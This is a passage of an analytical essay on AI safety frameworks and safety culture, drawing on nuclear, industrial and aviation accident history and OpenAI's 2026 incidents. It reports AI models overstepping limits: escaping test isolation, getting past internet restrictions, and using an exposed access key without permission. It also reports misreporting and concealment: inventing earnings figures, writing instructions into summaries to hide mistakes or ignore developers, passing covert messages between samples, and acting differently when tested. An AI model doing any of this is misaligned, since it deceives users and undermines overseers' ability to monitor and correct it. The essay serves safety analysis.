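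Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The table also shows the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best text from any company on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
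| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company published. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for rating only the frameworks instead. A framework is a formal commitment to an ongoing practice, while a research paper or system card may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish far more than small ones, which would bias the comparison in their favour. And system cards vary too much in detail, even within one company, to score consistently.

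These are sensible reasons, but they mean a company can earn marks for a safety culture by describing one. The chipmaker NVIDIA got the highest score on risk culture, 75 percent, for writing about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, interviewing engineers about early warning signs and running regular safety drills. Elon Musk's xAI scored 50 percent, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The researchers couldn't check whether NVIDIA held the drills or xAI sent out a survey. They acknowledge this problem and point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

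NVIDIA scored well on culture but only 16 percent overall. The rankings show the effect of grading text more clearly. Meta (21 percent) scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20 percent), whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments and DeepMind's vaguer wording.

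G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, placed third with 24 percent. The assessment discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. That advice may have led to a better policy, but a company that knows what the graders value would also score well if it changed only the text.

In the assessment, nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored 10 percent. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the version the researchers scored did not. This gap is relevant to the charge that nobody looks for dangers outside the list. OpenAI's staff may still do such work, but the company no longer promises it, so outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to if the work stopped.

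### What grading does to the text

Stelling and colleagues suggest that moving from the median score to 54 percent could make AI substantially safer, if better frameworks are associated with lower risk. That association could hold today but fail once companies start writing their frameworks to score well.

Suppose there are 20 developers, 10 careful and 10 careless. Before anyone grades safety frameworks, 8 careful developers and 2 careless ones publish detailed frameworks, so a detailed framework has an 80 percent chance of coming from a careful developer. Then someone publishes a league table, and developers copy the best text. Now all 10 careful developers and 7 careless ones have detailed frameworks. The average document is much better, but no model is safer, and the chance that a detailed framework comes from a careful developer has fallen to 59 percent (10 out of 17).

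Fines for broken promises could restore some of the lost information, because a careless company would hesitate to promise what it doesn't intend to do. In the example, if the threat of fines made 5 of the 7 careless developers and 1 careful one withdraw their detailed text, the chance that a developer with detailed text is careful would rise to 82 percent (9 out of 11). California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

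But fines also give a careful company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Some frameworks have become vaguer, although Stelling and colleagues don't establish why. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review safety decisions, while the third version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Neither change shows that the companies' practices got worse. Google DeepMind may have kept all three councils and lost marks only for leaving out their names.

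Outside reviews would solve some of this if they covered more than paperwork. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent on external audit, even though the company's third-party reviews cover only procedure. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in audits of military safety cases.

### Do frameworks imply too much confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and argues that the frameworks themselves mislead. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, but they write in their own names, not for the institute.

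Collman and colleagues point out that a framework can only list dangers somebody has thought of. Tests for those dangers can also miss an ability, so a low score shows only the least a model can do. Yet the frameworks often present a test result as a fact. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", where Collman and colleagues would add "we assess to" before "pose". None of the frameworks estimates the total risk, including the risk from unlisted dangers, so they argue that all the frameworks rest on the unstated assumption that the omitted risk is small enough to ignore.

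Their best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk. In the same policy, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it didn't understand them well enough.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers, including the total risk they think they are creating, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk they are willing to accept. They answer the objection that critics would attack any such numbers by saying that this is largely why developers should publish them.

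One reply is that a list of risks doesn't have to imply anything about risks it leaves out, just as a fire inspector who approves a building's exits makes no claim about its drains. This works as a defense of a framework that says plainly how little it covers, but not of Anthropic's promise of a compelling case, which was explicitly about threats the company wasn't testing for. Developers have also become more open about uncertainty since these frameworks appeared, as with OpenAI's handling of Astra and the limitations listed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The complaint about tone is therefore weaker than it was, although developers can admit uncertainty without estimating it.

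A harder objection is that a made-up number can become one more piece of paper safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger*, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure rested on little evidence, and it presumably helped them feel comfortable about launching. An AI developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rest on even less, since the developer would have nothing like NASA's record of past flights to learn from.

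But because the managers gave a number instead of only saying that the risk was acceptable, Feynman could show how unreasonable they were. He pointed out that their number meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In the end NASA lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

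## What hazardous industries learned about compliance and safety culture

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That October, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny published its report, *The Need for Change* (1979). It concluded that regulations as long and complicated as those for American nuclear plants could make the plants less safe. Power companies, their suppliers and the regulator all put immense effort into showing that plants met the requirements, and came to equate compliance with safety. The commission believed that "it is an absorbing concern with safety that will bring about safety".

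### Three Mile Island

The accident began when a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. One gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core cool.

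The regulator applied its strictest requirements only to equipment it classed as "safety-related". The relief valve wasn't in that class because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve wasn't because the relief valve stood in front of it.

Regulators and designers had also concentrated on the worst pipe break they could imagine, which automatic equipment has to handle within seconds. They paid much less attention to small, slow leaks, where the outcome depends on what the operators understand. AI safety frameworks also concentrate on the most severe harms, but the trouble at OpenAI in 2026 began with agents leaving each other messages.

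The Kemeny Commission also found that the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, had not acted on an earlier warning. In 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio, also designed by the company, made the same mistake with the emergency pumps, without serious consequences. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. That was 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company sent none. This would support the claim that checklists displace judgment only if the company dropped the matter because no rule covered it, and the memo is not evidence of that.

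The Kemeny commission based its view on testimony and documents, and it didn't compare heavily regulated plants with lightly regulated ones. It also criticised the regulator for enforcing its existing rules poorly, so the industry had both too many requirements and too little enforcement. The commission wanted a reorganised regulator, better training for operators, and an industry that set and policed its own standards of excellence. It did not recommend deregulation. Within months the power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, while the regulator added a long list of new requirements. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in later decades, but the two changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them worked.

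### A definition written after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. *Safety Culture* defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants are an overriding priority and get "the attention warranted by their significance".

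The advisory group described what this requires at three levels. Governments and company boards have to state a safety policy and pay for it. Managers have to make responsibilities clear, reward good practice and correct bad practice. Workers need a questioning attitude, a careful approach to their tasks, and the habit of telling others what they find. Before starting a job, for example, a worker should ask what could go wrong and what to do if it does. The group considered good procedures essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically".

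INSAG-4 treats rules and judgment as compatible, because a worker with a good safety culture follows the procedure and also thinks about it. Its definition requires that attention match significance, which is hard to apply at an AI developer. Nuclear engineers can rank most known faults by how much each adds to the chance of a meltdown, but nobody at OpenAI in June 2026 had a comparable way to rank an improvised message board.

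### Rules as limits and rules as support

Railway workers who want to put pressure on their employer without striking can "work to rule", following every instruction exactly until the trains run late. The tactic works because railways depend on staff who know when to bend the rules. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review of research on safety rules by Andrew Hale and David Borys, describes a 1991 survey of Dutch railway workers in which 95 percent thought they could never finish on time if they kept to the rules, and 79 percent thought there were too many.

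Hale and Borys found two models of rules in the research. In model 1, experts work out in advance the one best way to do a job and write it down. The rules limit workers' choices to prevent mistakes, and managers treat any departure as a violation to stamp out. In model 2, rules support skilled people, whose expertise lies largely in adapting the rules to situations more varied than any rule writer could foresee. A departure may mean that the rule needs changing. Hale and Borys think organisations can combine the models by treating the rule book as unfinished and having workers and managers regularly discuss where it doesn't fit.

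Whether it is safer to follow a rule or use judgment depends largely on how often the rule is wrong. Suppose a rule is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 situations. Someone who always follows it makes 20 mistakes. An expert who uses judgment spots 70 percent of the exceptions but wrongly departs from the rule in 5 percent of ordinary cases. That expert makes 55 mistakes, 6 from missed exceptions and 49 from needless departures. If the rule is wrong in 200 of 1,000 situations, the rule follower makes 200 mistakes and the expert makes 100. With these numbers, the expert makes fewer mistakes once exceptions exceed about one case in 15.

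Model 1 therefore suits hazards that behave the same way every time, such as electrical current in a machine awaiting repair. At an AI developer, it suits isolating test environments and controlling access to model weights, where good reasons for an exception are rare and a mistake can be severe. Model 2 suits elicitation and reading transcripts, since models change every few months and evaluators keep meeting behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the instructions.

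In the arithmetic, all mistakes count as equally serious, but a developer can let staff depart from the rule only to take more care. The expert's 49 needless departures are then extra checks, most of which waste only an afternoon.

### Do safety-climate surveys predict accidents?

Researchers usually study safety culture by asking workers questions such as how much their managers care about safety and whether supervisors cut corners under pressure. The answers measure safety climate, meaning workers' shared view of how much safety matters at their workplace. Several meta-analyses have compared climate with accidents. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative relationship, with injuries falling as climate improves.

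| Meta-analysis | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006) | Climate and accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | A work group's shared climate and injuries | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | An organisation's climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | Injuries and the organisation's later climate | −0.29 |

These correlations are modest, even after the researchers adjusted them upwards for imprecise measurement. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that a workplace with a worse-than-typical safety climate has about a 58 percent chance of a worse-than-typical injury rate, compared with 42 percent for a workplace with a better-than-typical climate. At −0.39, the chances are 63 and 37 percent.

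In many studies of safety climate and accidents, the same workers reported both, so a worker in a bad mood could make both look worse. Official injury counts have a different bias. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the injuries that 38 American construction contractors recorded for the government with medical insurance claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, and companies with a good climate had left out 47 percent. At those rates, if two companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate would record 19 and the one with the good climate 53, making the first look safer. This bias hides part of any real benefit of a good climate.

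Injuries can also worsen safety climate, because people who have seen colleagues get hurt will think less of their managers. Clarke found a consistent relationship between climate and accidents only in studies that counted accidents after measuring climate, which suggests that climate affects accidents. But Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. Probably each affects the other, and a dangerous job can also produce injuries and discontent without either causing the other.

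The most serious weakness for AI developers is that nearly all of this evidence concerns common injuries such as falls and cuts. BP's good injury record at Texas City was a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) came closer to studying major hazards by surveying staff at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the United States. Sites with better survey results tended to do better that year on several measures of plant performance, such as unplanned shutdowns, but the relationships with the following year's performance were weaker. None of the sites had a meltdown, so the survey can't show whether safety culture prevents one.

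There may never be enough major accidents to measure reliably how much a weak safety culture raises the risk of one. Suppose the world has 400 reactors, half with a weak culture, and that a weak culture raises the yearly chance of a major accident from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. There would be one accident about every 12 years. Researchers would need about 29 accidents to detect the difference reliably, which would take roughly 360 years. Far fewer companies build the most capable AI models, so a study of them would have an even smaller sample.

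### The trouble with blaming culture

Safety culture is also hard to define. In 2000, the Dutch researcher Frank Guldenmund listed more than a dozen definitions of safety culture and safety climate, which differed on whether culture consists of beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test more easily than whether its staff have a questioning attitude. INSAG-4 has a long appendix of questions to help with this, on matters such as training and how managers respond to problems, but an inspector could tick through them as mechanically as any other list. A company could also satisfy them with well-written answers, much as NVIDIA earned high marks for risk culture from what it wrote in its framework.

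Talking about culture can also shift blame down to staff. The advisory group's first report on Chernobyl, in 1986, mostly blamed the operators for violating rules. INSAG-7, its 1992 revision, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The designers had known about dangerous features and had not properly told the operators about them. Some of the actions the group had called violations hadn't broken any rule in force at the time. The group still thought poor safety culture had contributed, but now it meant the culture of the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including the designers and regulators.

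The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has written books on several industrial disasters, thinks culture matters but that most companies try to change it in the wrong way. In *Organising for Safety* (2019) he treats culture as how a group does things, and argues that an organisation's structure largely determines it. Campaigns to change employees' beliefs therefore achieve little if the people who decide about safety still answer to managers whose bonuses depend on production. He recommends that safety specialists report through their own chain of command to a senior executive, so that a plant manager acting alone can't overrule them.

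Hopkins had earlier studied the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers. A vessel had become extremely cold, and it shattered when workers restarted a flow of warm oil through it. Esso blamed the operators, but a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, blamed Esso for not teaching them about the danger. Esso had an elaborate safety management system, which its own assessors had rated well some months before the explosion. But it had never carried out a planned study of the hazards in that part of the plant, and in 1992 it had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne, which gave operators fewer chances to ask an engineer about something odd. Esso could have found this problem without surveying attitudes, and could have fixed it by moving some engineers back.

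Hopkins's evidence comes mostly from companies that had disasters, so it doesn't show how many companies with the same structure avoided them. But his advice is much easier to check than a claim about attitudes, because an outsider can ask whom an evaluator reports to and who can overrule her.

### David Robinson's essay

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", by David Robinson. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In a passage quoted by People Matters, he wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

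Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its problems in use and then improving the safeguards. In an interview with NPR's Scott Simon, republished by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He argues in his essay that the method guarantees periodic failures and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", which counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI's procedures had weakened their concern for safety.

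He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He told Simon that a tired airport mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a disaster, because other safeguards catch the mistake. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, he met no colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft flying safely, running reactors or stabilising the financial system, though he may not have met the few who had.

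Although Robinson calls the problem cultural, most of his proposals are closer to Hopkins's remedy. Redundant safeguards work regardless of what staff believe, and nuclear plants and airlines have some of the thickest procedure manuals.

Redundancy may also help less with AI than with reactors. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in 20, all three fail together once in 8,000 times. But if one test run in 100 involves a model able to get past all three, the overall chance of failure rises to about 1 in 100. A reactor's pumps don't try to get around their backups, while OpenAI's agents did look for ways out of their test environment. Robinson recognises part of this problem. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his warning that a model may notice an alignment test, behave well for a good score and act quite differently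 in real use.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also listed improvements to the security of its research environments, its work with outside evaluators and its live monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI had shelved a planned release that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which is some evidence that it does hold models back. But Pusateri said little about Robinson's complaint that staff sprint from one launch to the next.

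Robinson's job gave him a good view of how the safety reports came together but a more distant one of the engineering. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he isn't a programmer or data scientist and that his team explained the models' risks to outsiders. The article treats him as a fairly reliable witness, partly because he joined OpenAI sceptical of the predictions of catastrophe common in the field. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he says the decision to speak was entirely his.

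### Earlier complaints from staff

Other people at OpenAI had complained about its priorities years before. Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had taken second place to "shiny products" in the preceding years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were being "increasingly marginalized". He said his concerns began before November 2023.

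OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, so the framework can't have caused a decline that both men thought had begun earlier, though it could have made matters worse later. Leike's complaint that processes had suffered also suggests there was too little procedure.

People who resign in protest are likely to be unhappier than those who stay, but current employees have also spoken up. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI staff signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government to impose rules that would slow AI development.

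### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved the team in late July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior members reportedly moved to other teams to handle biological and cyber risks.

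OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since a company can spread a team's members around and still say the team exists.

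Hopkins's argument depends more on whom the specialists report to than on the team's name. They keep much of the independence he recommends if they report to the head of safety and she can delay a launch, but lose it if they answer day to day to the people building the product. OpenAI's statement covers the leaders but not the staff under them.

There is a reasonable case for spreading risk specialists across teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team can become the place where "warnings go to be filed rather than acted on", and that its members may be far from the people who know the models best. Longford supports both spreading specialists out and keeping them in a central team. Its engineers were too far from the plant to help the operators, but moving them back under the plant manager's control might have made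 it harder for them to object.

### Too much compliance or too little?

The public record includes admissions by OpenAI and testimony from people who have left the company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains OpenAI's admission about the July break-in. OpenAI also reported that when a model in training got past its internet restrictions in September, a monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model off automatically.

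| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped isolation in July 2026 | OpenAI | Documented |
| An automatic shut-off failed in September 2026 | OpenAI | Documented by the company, and Robinson cites it |
| OpenAI moves too fast and isn't careful enough | Robinson | Testimony, which OpenAI disputes |
| Safety staff lost influence before 2024 | Leike and Kokotajlo | Testimony from two people who left |
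| OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team | *Financial Times* | Disputed |

Most of this describes too little compliance. A shut-off that doesn't work is a safeguard that somebody failed to build or test properly. Haste, weak isolation and neglected processes are also failures to do ordinary safety work, and staff could have fixed them by following good procedures more closely.

Outside experts made a similar complaint about the framework itself. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed to the framework's requirement that OpenAI "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. If the model behind the break-in had reached that level, continuing to develop it without those safeguards would have broken the policy. But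 the experts were speaking only days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September. The dispute is over whether OpenAI applied its own threshold honestly and in time.

Part of Robinson's account comes closer to the charge that compliance displaces judgment. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models but ultimately kept training and deploying them, Infobae reports in Spanish. If so, the safety reports were candid and the company carried on regardless. This resembles what Michael Power called decoupling, in which the paperwork and the work proceed separately. It isn't evidence that writing the reports made anyone less watchful.

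Robinson says he could have stayed to fight for larger changes, but he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had little time for it. According to Playtech, that work included both developing and testing systems. Required tests may have used up hours that someone would have spent asking whether the whole approach was sound, but the launch schedule determined how busy staff were. A company that launched half as often would have run the same tests with time to spare. None of the OpenAI accounts describes a particular investigation that staff dropped to finish a listed test. Karnofsky's suspicion that Anthropic neglected ordinary security comes closer.

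A developer with too much compliance work could drop weak tests and give staff free time, but if the main problem is haste, managers will probably fill that time with the next launch. A company can also have both problems, as Three Mile Island did with too many rules and poor enforcement. So evidence that OpenAI complied too little doesn't rule out checkbox compliance elsewhere in the company, especially in its safety reports, where outsiders see the result and staff have the strongest reason to make the record look complete.

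## Practices meant to protect judgment beside the listed tests

Developers can't fix checkbox compliance by dropping the checklist, because several of OpenAI's failures in 2026 came from neglecting ordinary safety work. Most of the practices that developers and lawmakers introduced around that time keep the listed tests and add other measures, such as a report on overall risk, a way for staff to flag odd behaviour, or access for outsiders. The best evidence for some of these practices comes from older industries, and any of the practices could turn into paperwork.

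### Reports that describe the risk

In a Risk Report, Anthropic's staff have to explain how a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm, and the safeguards fit together. Anthropic also wants the reports to describe where its own measures fall short of those it recommends for the whole industry. Staff can call the risk high without triggering a halt, so they have less reason to interpret results favorably.

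The format also lets evaluators raise a worry that no test covers. One of the eight numbered claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 report is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the report considers the dangers that matter. An evaluator who has seen something outside the listed dangers can dispute that claim directly, whereas a table of test scores contains no such claim to dispute.

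Some evidence suggests that the reports bring out unwelcome facts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic used the August report to disclose an 11-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers and to downgrade a verdict it had given in February. A company trying to stay below a threshold would have had more reason to play this down. But Anthropic might have disclosed the gap under any policy, since many employees read the unredacted report and a concealed lapse would have looked far worse later. The classifiers were also the old policy's best-known success, yet they were off for the contractor chats for most of a year.

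Risk reports could become routine, because the easiest way to write one every three to six months is to update the numbers in the last one. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes writing an early assessment of this kind. His team made a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, then spent a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm, arguing that the risk from it was low. Writers who know the conclusion in advance can easily fall into the habit that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. One simple check is whether they ever lower their confidence in a claim from one edition to the next, as Anthropic did in August.

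Outside review could be a stronger check, but so far it has been limited. In February 2026 Anthropic said its policy didn't yet require outside review for its current models, and that it was running pilots. In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic's comments, METR adjusted some wording and part of its method but changed none of its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

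METR's openness about these terms makes the review more credible, but the veto means that readers see only the reviews a company has chosen not to block. Reviewers who work only from a report can find gaps in its argument, but they would miss an odd transcript that the report's writers never heard about.

### Flagging odd behaviour at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, sets out a process for handling strange model behaviour. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose a case and those leaders disagree, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026).

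The process makes someone responsible for unlisted warning signs, so an evaluator who finds a strange note in a transcript no longer has to work out which team should handle it. In the earlier example, only 41 percent of warnings had an effect. If the process raised the chance that staff would complete each of three steps (reporting a warning, labeling it correctly and taking responsibility for it) from 80 to 95 percent, the figure would rise to 69 percent (0.95³ × 0.8). Most of the remaining loss would come from staff lacking the authority to hold up work, since a process for disclosing cases doesn't by itself let anyone stop a training run.

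OpenAI released six cases along with the process. The table uses the discovery dates reported in Financial Express, and the last column shows the number of days from each date to September 16.

| Discovered in 2026 | What the models did | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Agents put task files on public websites, although the task told them to use only local files | 153 |
| May 25 | A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the earnings figures it couldn't find | 114 |
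| May 25 | A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 114 |
| May 25 | Models passed messages between separate training samples through an internal software service | 114 |
| July 9 | Models wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users | 69 |
| August 9 | An unreleased model wrote unrelated instructions into its summaries, including to ignore developers' messages | 38 |

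Under the new process, OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Each of the six cases took more than twice as long as the longer deadline. OpenAI concedes in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to report together.

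The May 25 case about messages closely resembles the late-May observation that never reached the leaders who let cyber evaluations resume in July. If someone had flagged the observation under the new process and OpenAI had classed it as a minor investigation, a public report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. More importantly, safety leaders would have known about the message board before anyone had to decide whether to continue.

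The deadlines don't cover the most serious cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slower "Large Investigation" track, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving other companies, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to delay a report that might reveal an unfixed security flaw. But a manager who wants a delay can now get one by calling a case complex, much as ambulance staff could change a response time by choosing when to start the clock. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice in the meantime, which would help if it did so routinely.

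A deadline cannot speed up discovery either. The uploads in the second May case happened in October 2025 and January 2026, so OpenAI took about seven months to notice the earlier one. OpenAI researchers have also tried looking for problems without specifying them in advance. They had AI models review old ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and look for anything the chatbot had done wrong. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method could find faults that nobody has written a test for, but it would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because flattered users tend to stay cheerful.

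OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) gives staff a separate way to report worries about the company's conduct. It lets them report anonymously and forbids colleagues to try to identify them. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that a newer version makes AI safety concerns their own category, with examples such as gaps in adversarial testing. OpenAI promises a reply within two business days and checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case.

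An engineer who fills in a form to flag a concern may feel that it is now somebody else's responsibility, even if nobody reads the form for a month. OpenAI could watch for this by counting how many flags led to a change in a run, safeguard or test. The number of published reports would be a poor measure because it would rise if staff flagged trivial concerns.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

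Aviation has half a century of experience with near-miss reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

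The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

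Denmark provides better evidence that protection makes people speak up. In 2001 it passed a law that made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and about 980 in the year after. Controllers surely didn't make 65 times as many mistakes, so they must have left most of them unreported before the law.

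Showing that reports prevent crashes is much harder. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft have also gained better engines and systems that warn pilots they are about to hit the ground. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. If AI developers learn the same way, OpenAI's process will help more with incidents like the break-in than with ones like the message board, which looked minor when staff found it.

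The comparison with OpenAI is loose for other reasons too. A pilot's report often admits her own mistake, while an evaluator who flags a model's behaviour usually has nothing to confess. She has more reason to fear delaying her colleagues' launch, and immunity from fines wouldn't remove that fear. Protection matters more for an engineer who knows she misconfigured a test environment. American pilots can also report to NASA, which has no stake in airline schedules, while OpenAI's staff report to their own leaders. A shared body that took confidential reports from every AI developer would be closer to the aviation model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which might eventually take on this role.

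### Safety cases for training runs

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and have recent versions of it try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's larger aim is a safety case for each training run, which it calls "an aspirational north star". It admits that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

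Like a Risk Report, a safety case gives colleagues an argument they can challenge by pointing out a danger that no check covers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about how to write safety cases for advanced AI "nascent".

To help with investigating incidents, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards, such as in write-once storage. This prevents an agent from changing the record to hide what it did, and an engineer from deleting a strange file while tidying up. The records are useful once someone has decided to investigate, but they don't ensure that anyone will.

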